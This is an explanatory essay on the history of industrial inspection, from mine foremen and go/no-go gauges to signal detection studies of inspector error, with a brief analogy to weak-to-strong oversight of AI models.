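# What industrial quality inspection history teaches about weaker inspectors overseeing skilled workers

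## What does it mean for a weaker inspector to oversee a skilled worker?

In industrial inspection, someone other than the worker examines the work and accepts or rejects it. Factories, mines, armies and governments came to employ inspectors during the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. Many inspectors could not have done the work they judged. Others could have, but they saw very little of it or had no authority to reject it. Their record bears on the newer problem of how people and weaker models can supervise AI systems whose work they could not have produced.

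In a Colorado coal mine around 1920, two men usually shared a "room", a working place that opened off one of the mine's side tunnels. One might lie on his side and swing a pick into the bottom of the coal seam until he had cut a slot about two feet deep. His partner drilled holes for blasting powder, laid track, or set timber props under the roof. A specialist fired the powder after everyone else had gone home, and the next morning the pair broke up the loosened coal and loaded it into cars. *Employes' Representation in Coal Mines* (Selekman and van Kleeck, 1924), based on fieldwork in 1920 and 1921, reported that miners enjoyed the independence of the job and the absence of close supervision. *The Miner's Freedom* (Goodrich, 1925) is about the working life of such men, and *Work Relations in the Coal Industry* (Dix, 1977) describes the same lack of constant supervision across American soft-coal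 mining in the decades when men still loaded coal by shovel.

A coal mine foreman visited each miner about once a day. *The Impact of Ground Control Research on the Safety of Underground Coal Miners* (Mark and Barczak, 2010) estimates that a typical foreman supervised about 80 miners and seldom spent more than five minutes with each during a shift. Spending five minutes with each of 80 miners would take six hours and forty minutes, not counting the walk between rooms.

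On that visit he checked, among other things, whether the miners had propped the roof properly. Falls of rock and coal killed 50,000 American coal miners in the twentieth century, more than all other kinds of underground accident combined. In 1912 the US Bureau of Mines, a federal research agency, was urging miners to set extra posts "even though they are in your way". But the company paid miners seventy-five or eighty cents per ton of coal, and they might or might not get extra for "dead work" such as setting props. Managers had therefore given miners a financial reason to skimp on the props that protected them.

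The mine foreman understood timbering. He had usually spent his life in coal mines and risen from the ranks, and Colorado required him to pass a difficult examination. But he saw only part of each miner's shift. When part of a roof fell overnight, the miner expected to be paid for clearing it, and the foreman might refuse, arguing that careful timbering would have held it. The miner blamed the rock, and the best evidence was presumably buried under it.

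### Why inspection became a separate job

*Between Craft and Class* (Haydu, 1991) describes how machinery makers relied on the skill and judgement of craftsmen for most of the nineteenth century. A craftsman who makes a whole axle checks it as he goes. Late in the century, employers who wanted to cut costs and raise output began to subdivide the work, change how they paid for it, tighten supervision, and give people without apprenticeships jobs that only craftsmen had done. A worker who performs one operation on one part has little way of knowing whether the finished machine will run, so someone else had to do the checking that craftsmen used to do.

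Henry Ford took this furthest. Montgomery (1983), in *The Past and Future of Workers' Control*, recounts that in 1914 Ford's Highland Park plant had 15,000 employees on standardized tasks, and that the company preferred machine operators who had nothing to unlearn. The machine shops alone had 510 overseers who could fire any operative. Even counting workers across the whole plant, that is fewer than thirty per overseer, compared with eighty in the mine. Montgomery quotes Goodrich, who held that this arrangement came from countless separate decisions about output, cost and profit, and that society had never chosen it.

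Pay could also give workers a reason to neglect quality. A *piece rate* pays a worker for each unit produced rather than for time worked, so it rewards good work only if someone rejects the bad units. Whole factories can face the same incentive. Soviet planners set each factory an output quota, and quantity was easy to count and hard to falsify. According to *Voenpriemka*, an archival study of Soviet weapons procurement (Harrison and Simonov, 2000), factories therefore sought leeway by lowering quality, to the detriment of users. In this case managers rather than workers evaded quality control, and some officials at every level helped them because they had their own quotas to meet.

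The third cause was distance between maker and buyer. A defence ministry that orders rifles from a factory hundreds of miles away has to write a *specification*, the requirements that the work must meet. Everyone can read it in advance. The quality of the finished weapon then depends on two things that Harrison and Simonov distinguish: whether the design meets the specification, and whether the producers followed the design. Soldiers learn how good the weapon is by using it, though only imperfectly in peacetime. Only the workers and managers know at first hand how they made it.

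An inspector who compares a piece of work with its specification can mistakenly pass a bad item (a *false accept*) or refuse a good one (a *false reject*). A false reject hurts the worker, who may lose the pay for that piece, and the manager, who is short one unit. Both are nearby and can argue with the inspector. A false accept mostly hurts a buyer or user who is somewhere else and doesn't know about it yet. An inspector who only wants to avoid arguments therefore has a reason to lean towards accepting, even if nobody offers a bribe or makes a threat.

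### Skill, information, time and power

"Weaker" can mean at least four things, and they come apart in practice.

An inspector can lack craft skill. The men who puddled iron (stirred it in the furnace to refine it), blew window glass or rolled steel had learned on the job, and Montgomery judges their knowledge of the work "far superior to that of their employers". Frederick Winslow Taylor, the engineer who founded "scientific management", largely agreed. He thought managers had to start by learning what their skilled workers knew, and he used stopwatch studies to find out. But he also held that a man fit to work at a trade could not understand its science without help from someone differently educated. Machinists doubted the experts' skill in turn. In 1908 Dennis O'Shea published a poem in his union's journal about a "demonstrator" who raises a lathe hand's output from one axle a day to twelve,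 then learns by telephone that the shop considers him "an incompetent Ass". The poem is a complaint and not evidence about actual output, but it suggests that the two sides could disagree about which was weaker in skill.

A skilled inspector can still lack information. A master gunsmith who inspects a finished rifle may not know whether the steel was of the proper grade or whether anyone tested the components. He can ask, but the people who know may have reasons to keep quiet. American Heritage, in an account of the anthracite coalfields, records a miner's answer when someone asked why he had not taken his complaints to the inspector: "if the boss was along with him I would sooner be still." The miner had nothing of his own to hide, but the boss's presence kept him from telling the inspector what he knew. Even when informants are honest, an inspector has to guess about work that is already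 finished. In Colorado the foreman went round on "measuring day", looked at the rock each miner had picked out of the coal, and estimated what the labour had been worth.

The mine foreman's problem is a lack of time, which tends to lead to a lack of information. Harrison and Simonov mention the Soviet bank officials who had to validate payments on building contracts. These officials had the resources to audit the paperwork but not to visit the sites, so they audited only the builders' own account of the work.

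The last kind of weakness is the lack of power to refuse. In February 1926 the Soviet army created the post of "military assistant" in defence factories, at first for sixteen to eighteen officers, who could watch, report and advise but could not veto a delivery. The US Bureau of Mines was in a similar position for much longer. Its engineers knew a great deal about why roofs fell, and for two generations they argued that every mine should have a systematic plan for supporting its roof, but the Bureau had no regulatory powers. When coal mines began to replace timber props with steel roof bolts in the late 1940s, they at first followed the bolting pattern strictly. A Bureau engineer told an Illinois mining meeting in 1950 that when nothing fell, some operators began to say openly that they were overbolting and to use fewer or shorter bolts.

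After an explosion killed 78 miners at Farmington in 1968, Congress made roof control plans compulsory and gave federal inspectors much wider enforcement powers. The rate of deaths from roof falls dropped by two-thirds in six years. Mark and Barczak say the cause might have been enforcement, changes in the operators' own standards, or protective equipment that the law required. They are confident only that new technology was not the main reason, since the technology already existed. The drop is still evidence that power matters separately from advice, because the Bureau's engineers had been giving much the same advice all along.

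The mine foreman had a lot of power over the miners. He decided who got the good rooms and who got the bad ones, and he could leave a man short of cars to load. He also had the skill, but he still missed most of what went on, so an inspector's strength in one respect does not obviously make up for weakness in another.

### Who employs the inspector

It also matters who can hire and dismiss the inspector. This is often the firm that does the work, the buyer, the state or the workers.

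Most inspectors work for the firm. In the Colorado mines these included the "fire boss", who checked every working place for gas and bad roof before the shift and reported to the foreman, and a company inspector who covered all the mines. A firm wants both sound work and output, and the person responsible for output can pressure the person responsible for sound work. Colorado law tried to prevent this by giving the foreman full charge underground and making it a misdemeanour for the mine's superintendent to interfere with him. Selekman and van Kleeck found that most superintendents virtually controlled the inside of the mine anyway, because the company held them responsible for production.

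A buyer can send its own inspectors. Every Soviet factory had its own department of technical control, but from 1930 defence plants also had military representatives, who worked in the same buildings, answered only to the defence ministry, and could accept or reject what the plant delivered.

The state inspects on behalf of people who have no contract, or who have little say in the one they have. Colorado's mine inspectors visited periodically, and the superintendent had to post their reports where the miners could read them. But employers can still influence inspectors who are paid by the state. Fishback (2005), in *The Irony of Reform*, examined how far large American employers subverted safety regulation, including the resources for enforcing it, between 1869 and 1930, and found that the extent varied by industry.

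Workers have sometimes employed inspectors or had authority over them. The window-glass workers' union of the late nineteenth century set the standard size of the blown cylinders from which its members cut window panes, and fined members for poor glass. It also obliged foremen to join the union and submit to its discipline, so they answered in part to the blowers they oversaw. Coal miners in some fields won the right to put their own man beside the company's weighmaster at the scales.

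The four can be hard to tell apart from outside. In October 1914, during a strike at the Colorado Fuel and Iron Company, an aide to John D. Rockefeller Jr. suggested a committee at each mine to enforce the state's mining laws and the company's safety rules. The company's president, J. F. Welborn, liked parts of the idea. He proposed that the manager pick the miners who would sit on the committee, men who "would in every sense of the word be safe", but that everyone should understand it to be as free as if the miners had chosen it. On paper, such a committee would have looked like inspection by the workers.

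### The same problem with AI systems

Developers train many AI models by having people rate the models' answers and then reinforcing the answers that the raters prefer. That works as long as the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that writes a million lines of complicated code. People would be unable to judge reliably whether the code did what the user wanted or was safe to run. The paper tested a stand-in for this problem by having small models supervise large ones. Here, an *overseer* is the person or AI model that judges or supervises another model's work, and *weak-to-strong oversight* is supervision of an AI system by people or models less capable than it is. Such an overseer may have too little skill, time or knowledge of how the model arrived at its output. Whether the overseer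 can reject the model's work depends on the company that runs the system.

### What kind of evidence there is

Much of the historical evidence comes from official inquiries, which tend to follow strikes and disasters and so show inspection at its worst. Their witnesses have a great deal at stake, but inquiries can also demand documents. Welborn's letter about "safe" miners is public because a federal commission subpoenaed the company's correspondence. Archives contain many similarly candid documents, but from only one side. Harrison and Simonov describe their account as a view from above, which relies heavily on the Soviet military's efforts to find out what the factories were doing. Investigators who went down the mine or onto the shop floor saw things that nobody reported to head office, though only in a few places and for a short time.

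None of these sources can count the bad parts that an inspector passes and nobody later notices, because the records show those parts as good. Counting false accepts requires someone who already knows which parts are bad. Experiments are therefore more important than their number suggests, because the experimenter can give an inspector items of known quality and record which ones the inspector accepts. Mathematical models of inspection cost even less than experiments. They can be used to calculate how often a worker should cheat and how often an inspector should check, given what each stands to gain, but the modeller has usually assumed those gains.

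## How can someone who could not do the work check it?

A French artillery officer of the 1750s had probably never cast a cannonball, but he could tell when one was too big by trying to pass it through a ring as wide as the cannon's barrel. If the ball stuck in the ring, it would stick in the gun. A ball that was too small was harder to detect. It went down the barrel easily, but the powder gases leaked around it and the shot lost range and accuracy. Officers judged small balls by eye, which took experience.

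Jean-Baptiste de Gribeauval began to reform the French artillery in the 1760s. According to the London Review of Books' review of *Engineering the Revolution*, Ken Alder's 1997 history of French weapons-making, his followers gave inspectors another, slightly narrower ring through which the ball must *not* pass. An officer could now reject small balls without an experienced eye. The reformers also insisted that the arsenal at Strasbourg make all the rings. They suspected that some inspectors had personal or financial ties to the people whose work they judged.

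Rings like these are *gauges*, tools that let an inspector check whether a dimension is within its permitted limits without using craft judgement. The distance between those limits is the *tolerance*.

### How a plug gauge works

Say a specification calls for a hole between 10.00 and 10.02 millimetres across. The tolerance is about a fifth the thickness of a sheet of paper, and cutting a hole that accurately takes some skill. An inspector checks it with a handle that has a polished steel cylinder at each end. The "go" cylinder is 10.00 mm in diameter and the "no-go" cylinder is 10.02 mm.

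The inspector pushes the go end of the gauge into the hole. If it doesn't enter, the hole is smaller than 10.00 mm and she rejects the part, though the machinist may be able to enlarge the hole and send it back. If the go end enters, she turns the gauge around and tries the no-go end. If that enters too, the hole is larger than 10.02 mm and the part is probably scrap, because the removed metal is hard to replace. If the no-go end stays out, she accepts the part. She can do all this without measuring the hole or knowing what it is for.

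Quality Magazine's *The Infamous No-Go Gage* points out that problems start when the hole is close to one of the limits, because the result then depends on how hard the inspector pushes and the exact size of the plug. Another Quality Magazine article explains that the plug's size matters because no toolmaker can make a cylinder of exactly 10.02 mm. If the plug is 10.021 mm, it won't enter a hole of 10.0205 mm, and the inspector will pass a hole that is too big. If the plug is 10.019 mm, it will enter a hole of 10.0195 mm, and she will reject a good part. Whoever orders the plug is choosing between false accepts and false rejects in borderline cases, and the inspector may never find out which they chose.

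A bad hole can also pass comfortably. Suppose it is oval, 10.01 mm across one way and 10.05 mm the other. The go end enters, the no-go end catches on the narrow sides, and the inspector accepts the hole. A hole that is the right size at its mouth but too wide further in will pass for the same reason. Modern Machine Shop's *Tips for Anticipating Hole Conditions* recommends finding such errors by comparing the diameter at three depths, but this takes longer and requires an instrument that can measure the diameter.

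The plug also doesn't test the metal around the hole, which may be cracked, too soft, or the wrong alloy. *Conservative Innovators and Military Small Arms* (Raber, Malone and colleagues, 1989), a history of the US government's Springfield Armory in Massachusetts, gives an example from 1891. A supplier had sent castings for firing pins that the armoury could have machined to exactly the right size, but the finished pins would have bent out of shape in use. The commanding officer could tell because the castings could be forged cold, unlike the right metal.

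### French muskets and the meaning of "correct"

A musket has many more dimensions than a cannonball, and French musket makers did not want the state to gauge their muskets. The army bought muskets through merchants, who subcontracted the work to artisans. A gunsmith filed the parts of each lock (the mechanism that strikes the spark) until they fitted one another. A part from one lock would not usually fit another, so it was hard to define a correct size. The artillery's engineers had studied mathematics and technical drawing but lacked the gunsmiths' skill, and constant local bargaining determined whether a piece was good enough. Gauges and exact drawings offered the engineers a way to avoid this bargaining.

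On paper the engineers could also enforce their demands by having disobedient workers imprisoned. But the merchants could appeal over their heads to the royal court, or sell their guns in the Americas, where buyers were less demanding. The artisans could riot, and they had easy access to weapons. The gunsmith Honoré Blanc worked on making locks from interchangeable parts in the dungeon of the Château de Vincennes, partly for his own protection. In July 1785 he showed visitors, including Thomas Jefferson, then the American ambassador, that he could assemble working locks from bins of mixed parts. Some of the gunsmiths who came to watch were furious, according to the BBC's *How interchangeable parts revolutionised the way things are made*.

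Blanc later opened a factory at Roanne, which by the start of the nineteenth century was making ten thousand locks a year, although his costs were high and his workers still did a lot of filing by hand. By then Napoleon had put Jean-Jacques-Basilien Gassendi in charge of the artillery, and Gassendi thought the project was mistaken. He believed that imperfect parts did not matter if the musket worked, and that inspectors should not be too strict. In tests he arranged himself, as few as 3 per cent of Blanc's locks could exchange parts. The Roanne factory closed in 1807.

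Blanc was checking whether each part matched a standard, while Gassendi was checking whether the gun would fire. Gassendi's influence with Napoleon certainly helped him, but American experience also gives his view some support. Officers there argued that interchangeable parts would let soldiers repair muskets in the field, but Raber and colleagues conclude that the parts apparently had little to do with field repairs. French soldiers might have settled the question by using Blanc's locks, but the authorities did not let him engrave his factory's name on them, so nobody could easily tell them from ordinary ones.

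### Thirty-four years at Springfield

The US Army took up the idea in earnest in 1815. Its Ordnance Department wanted uniform muskets from its two armouries, at Springfield and at Harpers Ferry in Virginia, and from private contractors. They all worked from a "pattern arm", a sample musket to copy. An inspector would look over a new musket, weigh the barrel and try the lock. This was enough to catch gross errors. In 1796 an examiner had found a Springfield barrel that was more than a pound heavier than the pattern, and a ramrod whose steel was "no good". But the pattern did not show how much a copy could differ from it and still be accepted.

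Major James Dalliba inspected Springfield in 1819 and reported that every worker had gauges for the parts he made. Raber and colleagues have good evidence for doubting this. In 1828 Captain R. L. Baker and the armourer Benjamin Moor examined a hundred muskets that Springfield had made in 1819 and 1820. They measured about 280 dimensions on every lock. At four measurements a minute, the hundred locks would have taken 117 hours. On the tumbler, one of the moving parts inside the lock, the gap between the largest and smallest reading averaged 0.03 inches. A worker comparing a part with a gauge can feel a difference of about 0.001 inches, so the men who made these tumblers can hardly have been working to gauges in the modern sense.

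Baker and Moor also swapped parts among five of the locks. Of the twenty possible swaps for each part, fourteen worked for the sear (the catch that the trigger releases), three for the hammer, and none for the pan that held the priming powder. But 99 of the 100 locks functioned, though some triggers needed a pull of 7 pounds and others 27. Gassendi might have accepted nearly all of the locks, while Blanc might have rejected nearly all of them.

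Progress was slow partly because the gauges were very hard to make. In 1821 the head of the Ordnance Department ordered a set for inspectors, and a year later Springfield had not finished it. The gauge-maker filed each gauge by hand, trying it against the sample part again and again, and if he took off too much metal he had to start over. By 1823 the inspectors of contractors' muskets had about eleven gauges, but only the one for the bore had both a go and a no-go plug. For everything else, the inspector still had to judge whether the fit was close enough.

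Most contractors had no gauges before 1840, only pattern muskets. When some began asking for gauges in the late 1820s, Ordnance officers considered the requests unusual. So for years the inspectors had a more exact version of the requirements than the contractors who had to meet them.

Springfield's stock of gauges grew from 382 in 1834 to 754 in 1842. By 1849 its workers were making lock parts so nearly alike that they could harden them before assembly, even though a file could do little to correct a bad fit once the parts were hard. Raber and colleagues count this as practical interchangeability, which the department had set out to achieve 34 years earlier.

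Uniformity was expensive for contractors too. *Tool of the Month*, Alexander's article for the American Precision Museum, quotes the memoir of Richard Lawrence, whose Vermont firm made rifles for the government in the 1840s. Lawrence expected to lose about 38 per cent of the work to bad material and workmanship. During the California gold rush, the firm mixed this "second quality" work with some good parts and sold it at the full government price to other buyers, whom the army's gauges did not protect.

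### Resistance at Harpers Ferry

Harpers Ferry had a different problem. *The U.S. Armory at Harpers Ferry* (Lee, 2006) describes armourers who saw themselves as artisans with rights over how they worked and feared that the new methods would turn them into machine-minders. Their superintendent, James Stubblefield, had little reason to welcome reform either, because he and a few allied families controlled the armoury's jobs and contracts.

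In 1819 the gunmaker John Hall arrived at Harpers Ferry with a contract to make 1,000 rifles from interchangeable parts. Stubblefield offered him some of the most derelict workshops. At the end of 1822 Hall announced that he could make identical arms "by the hands of common workmen", and by 1827 he was using 63 gauges. His claim seems to have been sound. Simeon North, a private maker, later produced the same rifle, and in 1987 a curator and a Yale professor found that a breech block made at Harpers Ferry in 1838 was interchangeable with one North had made in 1832. They tested only one pair of parts, but nobody has tested most of the period's other claims even that far.

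Gauges also affected wages. They let Springfield refuse to pay for any part that did not fit. They also gave workers some protection, since an inspector who disliked a man could no longer simply call his work poor. The armourers at Harpers Ferry seem to have noticed mainly the drawbacks of stricter inspection. Thomas Dunn, who replaced Stubblefield in 1829, imposed strict standards that cut into their piece-rate earnings, and banned drinking, gambling and loitering on the premises. Early in 1830 a former worker named Ebenezer Cox murdered him in his office. Cox's own grievance was that Dunn had refused to rehire him, but after his execution the armourers treated him as a folk hero. In 1842 the whole workforce went on strike for a week and sent a delegation to President Tyler to complain that new regulations had made them "mere machines of labor", but the strike failed.

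### Firing the barrel

No gauge could show whether a musket barrel would burst, so the armouries fired it. By 1810 Springfield was firing every barrel twice, each time with one ball and an eighteenth of a pound of powder, about 25 grams. The charge in a *proof test* is normally heavier than a soldier would use, so a barrel that survives should have some strength to spare. The inspector has to load the barrel correctly, stand clear, and examine it afterwards. He does not need to know how to weld a barrel or why one split, and the welder can hardly dispute that it did.

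Most barrel failures came from bad welds or poor iron. But proof firing, which uses a heavy charge, exposes only the flaws that give way under that load. A barrel with a weak seam may survive two proof firings at the armoury and open up after months of use, and the heavy charge may itself have started the crack. Raber and colleagues note that Springfield's barrel tests sometimes missed flaws in the metal.

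Proof firing also comes late, after the armoury has already put labour into the barrel. In 1844 an Ordnance officer, P. V. Hagner, tried testing barrels straight after the first boring. He filled them with water and drove in a piston until the pressure reached 7,000 pounds per square inch, which revealed bad welds that were otherwise invisible. During the Second World War Springfield magnetized its barrels so that iron filings would gather at small cracks. This method found so many cracks that people at the armoury questioned whether they should be rejecting the barrels, since the flaws were often too slight to cause trouble in proof firing.

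With some products the test destroys what it tests, and navies that fired at armour plate could only fire at a sample.

### When checking is easier than making

The inspectors in these cases had an easier job than the makers because other people had already done some difficult work, such as stating the requirement so that everyone read it the same way. Before Gribeauval's reforms, each French province had its own units, so the same written size could mean different lengths in different places. *The Gribeauval system, or the issue of standardization in the 18th century* (Berkowitz and Dumez, 2016) describes how Gribeauval sent standard copper measuring rods to every arsenal and made checks on delivery systematic. One captain marvelled that a wheel rim from Auxonne now fitted a hub from Strasbourg or Metz.

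The requirement also has to concern something an instrument can measure, such as the width of a bore. Instruments mostly could not measure surface finish and general workmanship, and Springfield's inspectors kept judging those by eye until the armoury closed in 1968.

Finally, both sides have to trust the test. In 1764 Gribeauval compared his light cannon with the old heavy ones at Strasbourg. The committee included opponents of his, and all the officers of the garrison came to watch. The light guns' range was only 5 to 10 per cent shorter. One opponent still dismissed the trials later as "mysterious operations", perhaps because he resented losing. An opponent of the reforms also made the more serious point that the result of such a test depends on the skill of whoever runs it.

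Computer programs that check mathematical proofs meet these conditions unusually well, provided someone has stated the theorem correctly. People disagree about how much other work meets them.

### Who looks after the gauge?

Gauges reduced the skill needed on the shop floor, but much of that skill was needed again in the toolroom. By 1872 Springfield owned 6,725 gauges, worth $42,031, more than any other kind of tool it had. Somebody had to make them and notice when they wore out. A slot gets wider with use and starts to accept parts that are too big. Alexander counted 83 holes and 89 slots, all unlabelled, in a photograph of a gauge set from Lawrence's time. He suggests that some may have been spares for when others wore out, and wonders whether the lack of labels meant that only trained inspectors could use the set.

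Checking a gauge also takes skill. A plug gauge can be slightly out of round or tapered, and Quality Magazine's *Calibration Mistakes Plain Plug Gages* warns that an ordinary calibration is unlikely to reveal roundness errors. Until 1944, Springfield let foremen and inspectors decide when to verify the gauges that machine operators used, and they tended to wait until parts failed inspection. Waiting for failures exposes a worn gauge only if the inspector's own gauge has not worn in the same way.

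Setting the limits was harder still. Until the First World War, most of Springfield's gauges had no tolerances, and the inspector, as one officer put it, carried them "under his hat". This caused trouble in 1917, when the army wanted private firms to make the same rifle but could not send them what the inspectors knew. Springfield later put tolerances on its drawings, but many were tighter than the rifle needed. The chief inspector at a Remington plant kept on his wall a rifle made entirely of rejected parts, and it shot well.

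The same thing happened on a larger scale with the M1 rifle in the Second World War. For some critical parts, more than half the pieces did not meet the drawings, but 98 per cent of finished rifles passed their functioning test. Inspectors regularly used only about thirty of the 550 final gauges and relied on their knowledge of which parts would work. In 1944 a new head of inspection set out to make every part meet its gauge, and production fell well behind quota.

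In 1924 the army asked Springfield's engineers for gauges to check a pistol that Colt was making, and they designed the gauges from the drawings alone. The work took nearly seven years, and when they tried the gauges on Colt's parts in 1932, the parts did not fit at all. The Ordnance Department now had proof that Colt was departing from the specification. But the pistols worked, and rejecting so many parts would have cost more than the gauges had, so the department remade the gauges to fit the pistols. This was probably sensible, though it meant that Colt had in effect set the standard for its own work.

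## How much bad work got past an honest inspector?

David Embrey (1976), in *Signal Detection Theory in the Analysis and Optimisation of Industrial Inspection Tasks*, cites a 1973 estimate that nine-tenths of all inspection in the United Kingdom depended on unaided human beings. Needle inspectors, for example, found bent needles by rolling them under their palms on a flat table. Vacuum cleaner testers could tell several kinds of fault apart by the sound of the running machine.

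Workers and managers sometimes deceived inspectors or pressured them to pass bad work. But inspectors also made many mistakes when nobody was deceiving or pressuring them. Researchers have counted these mistakes by giving inspectors batches whose quality was already known, usually from a slower or more expert examination of the same pieces. That examination may contain a few errors too.

### What the tests found

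Judi See's *Visual Inspection Reliability Study* (2014) summarized research going back to the 1950s for people who make nuclear weapon parts. Error rates of 20 to 30 per cent were common. Inspectors missed bad pieces more often than they rejected good ones. They also differed a lot from one another, and no defect was found by all of them.

Inspectors' accuracy depends heavily on the difficulty of the task. *The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century*, by See, Drury and colleagues, reports that errors can be as rare as one in a thousand when the choice between accepting and rejecting is very simple. But detection was only around 50 per cent in studies of inspectors looking for cracks in metal, even though they coated it with a liquid that seeps into cracks and makes them visible. Lean Journey's *100% Final Inspection is Not 100% Accurate* credits Joseph Juran, an American quality engineer,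 with the estimate that checking every piece is about 87 per cent effective. That is a plausible average, but a factory could not safely assume that its own inspectors matched it.

See's team then tested 82 people who regularly inspected nuclear weapons parts at work. The parts were small foil tabs from components that matter both for detonating the weapon and for keeping it safe. After training to 90 per cent accuracy, the inspectors looked for eight kinds of defect, including creases, tears and fingerprints. *Visual Inspection Reliability for Precision Manufactured Parts* reports that they rejected 85 per cent of the defective parts, but also 35 per cent of the acceptable ones. In preliminary results, accuracy had ranged from about 10 per cent on some kinds of defect to about 90 per cent on others. The inspectors knew they were in an experiment, which may have made them stricter than usual.

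*The Illusion Of Quality* (Scazzero and Longenecker) reports an experiment at an electronics company in which inspectors accepted a high proportion of electrical connections that they should have rejected. *Solder Joint Failure Detection* (Keller, 1989) examined solder joints that had failed in missiles and communications equipment. Inspectors had been judging joints by features such as brightness and smoothness, which had proved neither effective nor efficient. If a bright, smooth joint can still fail, an inspector who applies the standard perfectly will pass bad joints.

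### A batch of a thousand pieces

Suppose a factory makes 1,000 pieces, of which 50 are bad. The inspector catches 80 per cent of the bad pieces and wrongly rejects 4 per cent of the good ones. This is a respectable performance by the standard of these studies.

The inspector rejects 40 of the 50 bad pieces and passes the other 10. She also rejects 38 of the 950 good pieces. The customer receives 922 pieces, of which 10 are bad, so she has cut the share of bad work from 5 per cent to about 1 per cent. But 38 of the 78 pieces in her reject bin are good, so a worker who protested every rejection would be right almost half the time.

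Better workmanship makes this problem worse. If only 10 of the 1,000 pieces were bad, the same inspector would reject 8 of them and about 40 good ones, so five out of six rejections would be mistakes. If she had the error rates of the nuclear weapons inspectors, she would let through seven or eight of the original 50 bad pieces and reject about 330 good ones.

### Adding a second inspector

The factory could have a second inspector check the 922 pieces that the first one accepted. If she is equally good and her mistakes are independent of the first inspector's, she finds 8 of the 10 remaining bad pieces and lets 2 through, though she also rejects about 36 more good ones. But if she has exactly the same blind spots, perhaps because the same person trained them both, she finds none of the 10. The same could happen if one AI model checked another's work and shared its errors.

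Actual results fall somewhere in between. Embrey describes a 1957 study of ball bearings in which the first inspection found 63 per cent of the defects and a repeat inspection found another 16 per cent. If the two inspections had been equally good and independent, the repeat would have found 63 per cent of the remaining 37 per cent, or about 23 per cent. It found about two-thirds of that. There is no record in the study of whether a different person did the second inspection, but even two different inspectors would probably tend to miss the same defects, because some defects are harder to see than others and those are mostly the ones that get past the first inspector.

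Harris and Chaney (1969), whose work Embrey also reviews, had ten inspectors independently examine the same electronic module. Each extra inspector up to the sixth improved the detection of critical defects, which then levelled off. Detection of less important defects was still improving at the tenth inspector. If each inspector had independently caught 80 per cent of the critical defects, three would have left less than 1 per cent, and the next three would have had almost nothing to find. The inspectors must have caught much less than 80 per cent each, or missed many of the same defects.

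A 1973 laboratory experiment came closer to the ideal. Two people with a screen between them looked for defective rings on a conveyor belt for 45 minutes. Together they found more defects than one person working alone, and the improvement was about what would be expected if their misses were independent. Their performance also declined less over the session. Embrey cautions that the defects were considerably easier to spot than those in a normal factory.

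The statistician W. Edwards Deming thought factories usually got the opposite result. He warned in *Out of the Crisis* that two inspectors could be less reliable than one, because each relies on the other to do the job. If each of two independent inspectors slackens until she catches only 55 per cent of the bad pieces, together they catch about 80 per cent, which is what one careful inspector caught alone. If they slacken further, the two together catch less than the one careful inspector did. The laboratory experiments don't refute Deming, since people in a short experiment have less reason to slacken than people who share a bench for years.

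See's experiment also tested getting a second opinion only where the first inspector was unsure. Inspectors rated their confidence in each decision, and someone else re-examined 40 parts that had received low or medium ratings. In April 2014, with the data still coming in, See thought this might improve accuracy, but the final analysis found it neither effective nor efficient. One likely reason is that an inspector who overlooks a crease has no reason to feel unsure about the part.

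### When bad pieces are rare

Embrey's thesis applies *signal detection theory*, which separates two reasons why inspectors make mistakes. The inspector forms an impression of how bad each piece looks. Some good pieces look worse than some bad ones, so she needs a cut-off. Her *sensitivity* is how well her impressions separate good pieces from bad, and her *criterion* is where she puts the cut-off. If she moves the cut-off to catch more bad pieces, she also rejects more good ones.

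Where should she put it? The theory's answer is to reject a piece when

(chance that a bad piece would look like this) ÷ (chance that a good piece would look like this)

is greater than

(share of good pieces ÷ share of bad pieces) × (cost of a false reject ÷ cost of a false accept).

When 5 per cent of pieces are bad, there are 19 good pieces for every bad one, and when one in 1,000 is bad, there are 999. If the costs stay the same, an inspector in the second case needs evidence more than fifty times as strong before she should reject a piece.

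An inspector can catch a much smaller share of bad pieces when they become rare, even if her eyesight and effort stay the same. Suppose that when 5 per cent of the work is bad, she catches 80 per cent of the bad pieces and wrongly rejects 4 per cent of the good ones, and that this is the best compromise given what each mistake costs. The factory then improves until only one piece in 1,000 is bad. If her impressions of good and bad pieces follow bell curves of equal width, her best compromise is now to catch about 25 per cent of the bad pieces and reject about one good piece in 2,000.

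In 1968 Harris gave four groups of inspectors work with different defect rates and found that they detected a smaller proportion of defects when defects were rarer. Baker and Schuck reanalysed the data in 1975, calculated that sensitivity had been about the same in every group, and concluded that Harris was wrong. Embrey thinks both were right in their own terms. The inspectors could tell good from bad equally well throughout, but those who saw few defects demanded more evidence before calling something a defect. Harris's measure presumably matters more to customers, because they receive the defective pieces that inspectors miss.

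In another study, carried out in a factory in 1969, Fox and Haslegrave found the expected pattern when inspectors examined stationary screws, but no significant effect when the screws moved past on a conveyor. Embrey suspects the belt moved so fast that its speed outweighed every other factor.

A factory can therefore easily overestimate its inspectors. If it tests them on a batch in which a fifth of the pieces are bad, they will probably catch a larger share of the defects than they do on the production line. Boredom may add to the problem, though the evidence is mixed. People who watch for faint signals in a laboratory tend to miss more of them over time. But when Belt (1971) gave the same people both a task of that kind and a realistic inspection task, they got worse only at the laboratory task. Their comments suggested that they had cared more about the inspection.

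See and colleagues say that human detection becomes ineffective at the defect rates of modern mass production, which can be one in a million. An inspector who examined a part every five seconds for eight hours a day would see one bad part about every 174 working days. Even if she rejected only one good part in 1,000, she would reject 1,000 good parts for every bad one she could find.

In 1964 Wilkinson proposed adding artificial defects to the work so that inspectors would see defects more often and expect them. Inspectors would then catch more real defects but also reject more good pieces. Embrey therefore thinks the method suits jobs where false rejects cost little and the artificial defects are easy to remove afterwards.

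### Pieces close to the line

Inspectors also have to decide about pieces that only just fail. Say the upper limit for a shaft is 10.02 millimetres and the instrument reads 10.021. Rejecting the shaft means paperwork and perhaps an argument, and the reading might be slightly off anyway, so the inspector writes down 10.02. Juran used the term *flinching* for recording a borderline failure as a pass, which an inspector can do without thinking of herself as dishonest.

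Flinching leaves a trace in the records. The number of shafts at each size should change smoothly across the limit. If an inspector flinches, there are too many readings exactly at the limit of 10.02 and hardly any just above it. Someone who knows nothing about shafts can spot this on a chart, though the chart won't show which shafts were too big. A factory could also have one person take the reading without knowing the limit and another compare the reading with the limit.

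The inspector in this example had a point about the instrument. Wheeler (2021) explains in *Tightened 100-Percent Inspection* that measurement error always causes some pieces to be misclassified, however carefully a factory checks every one. Some factories respond by setting the inspector's limit a little inside the customer's, but Wheeler argues that the extra safety may cost more than it is worth.

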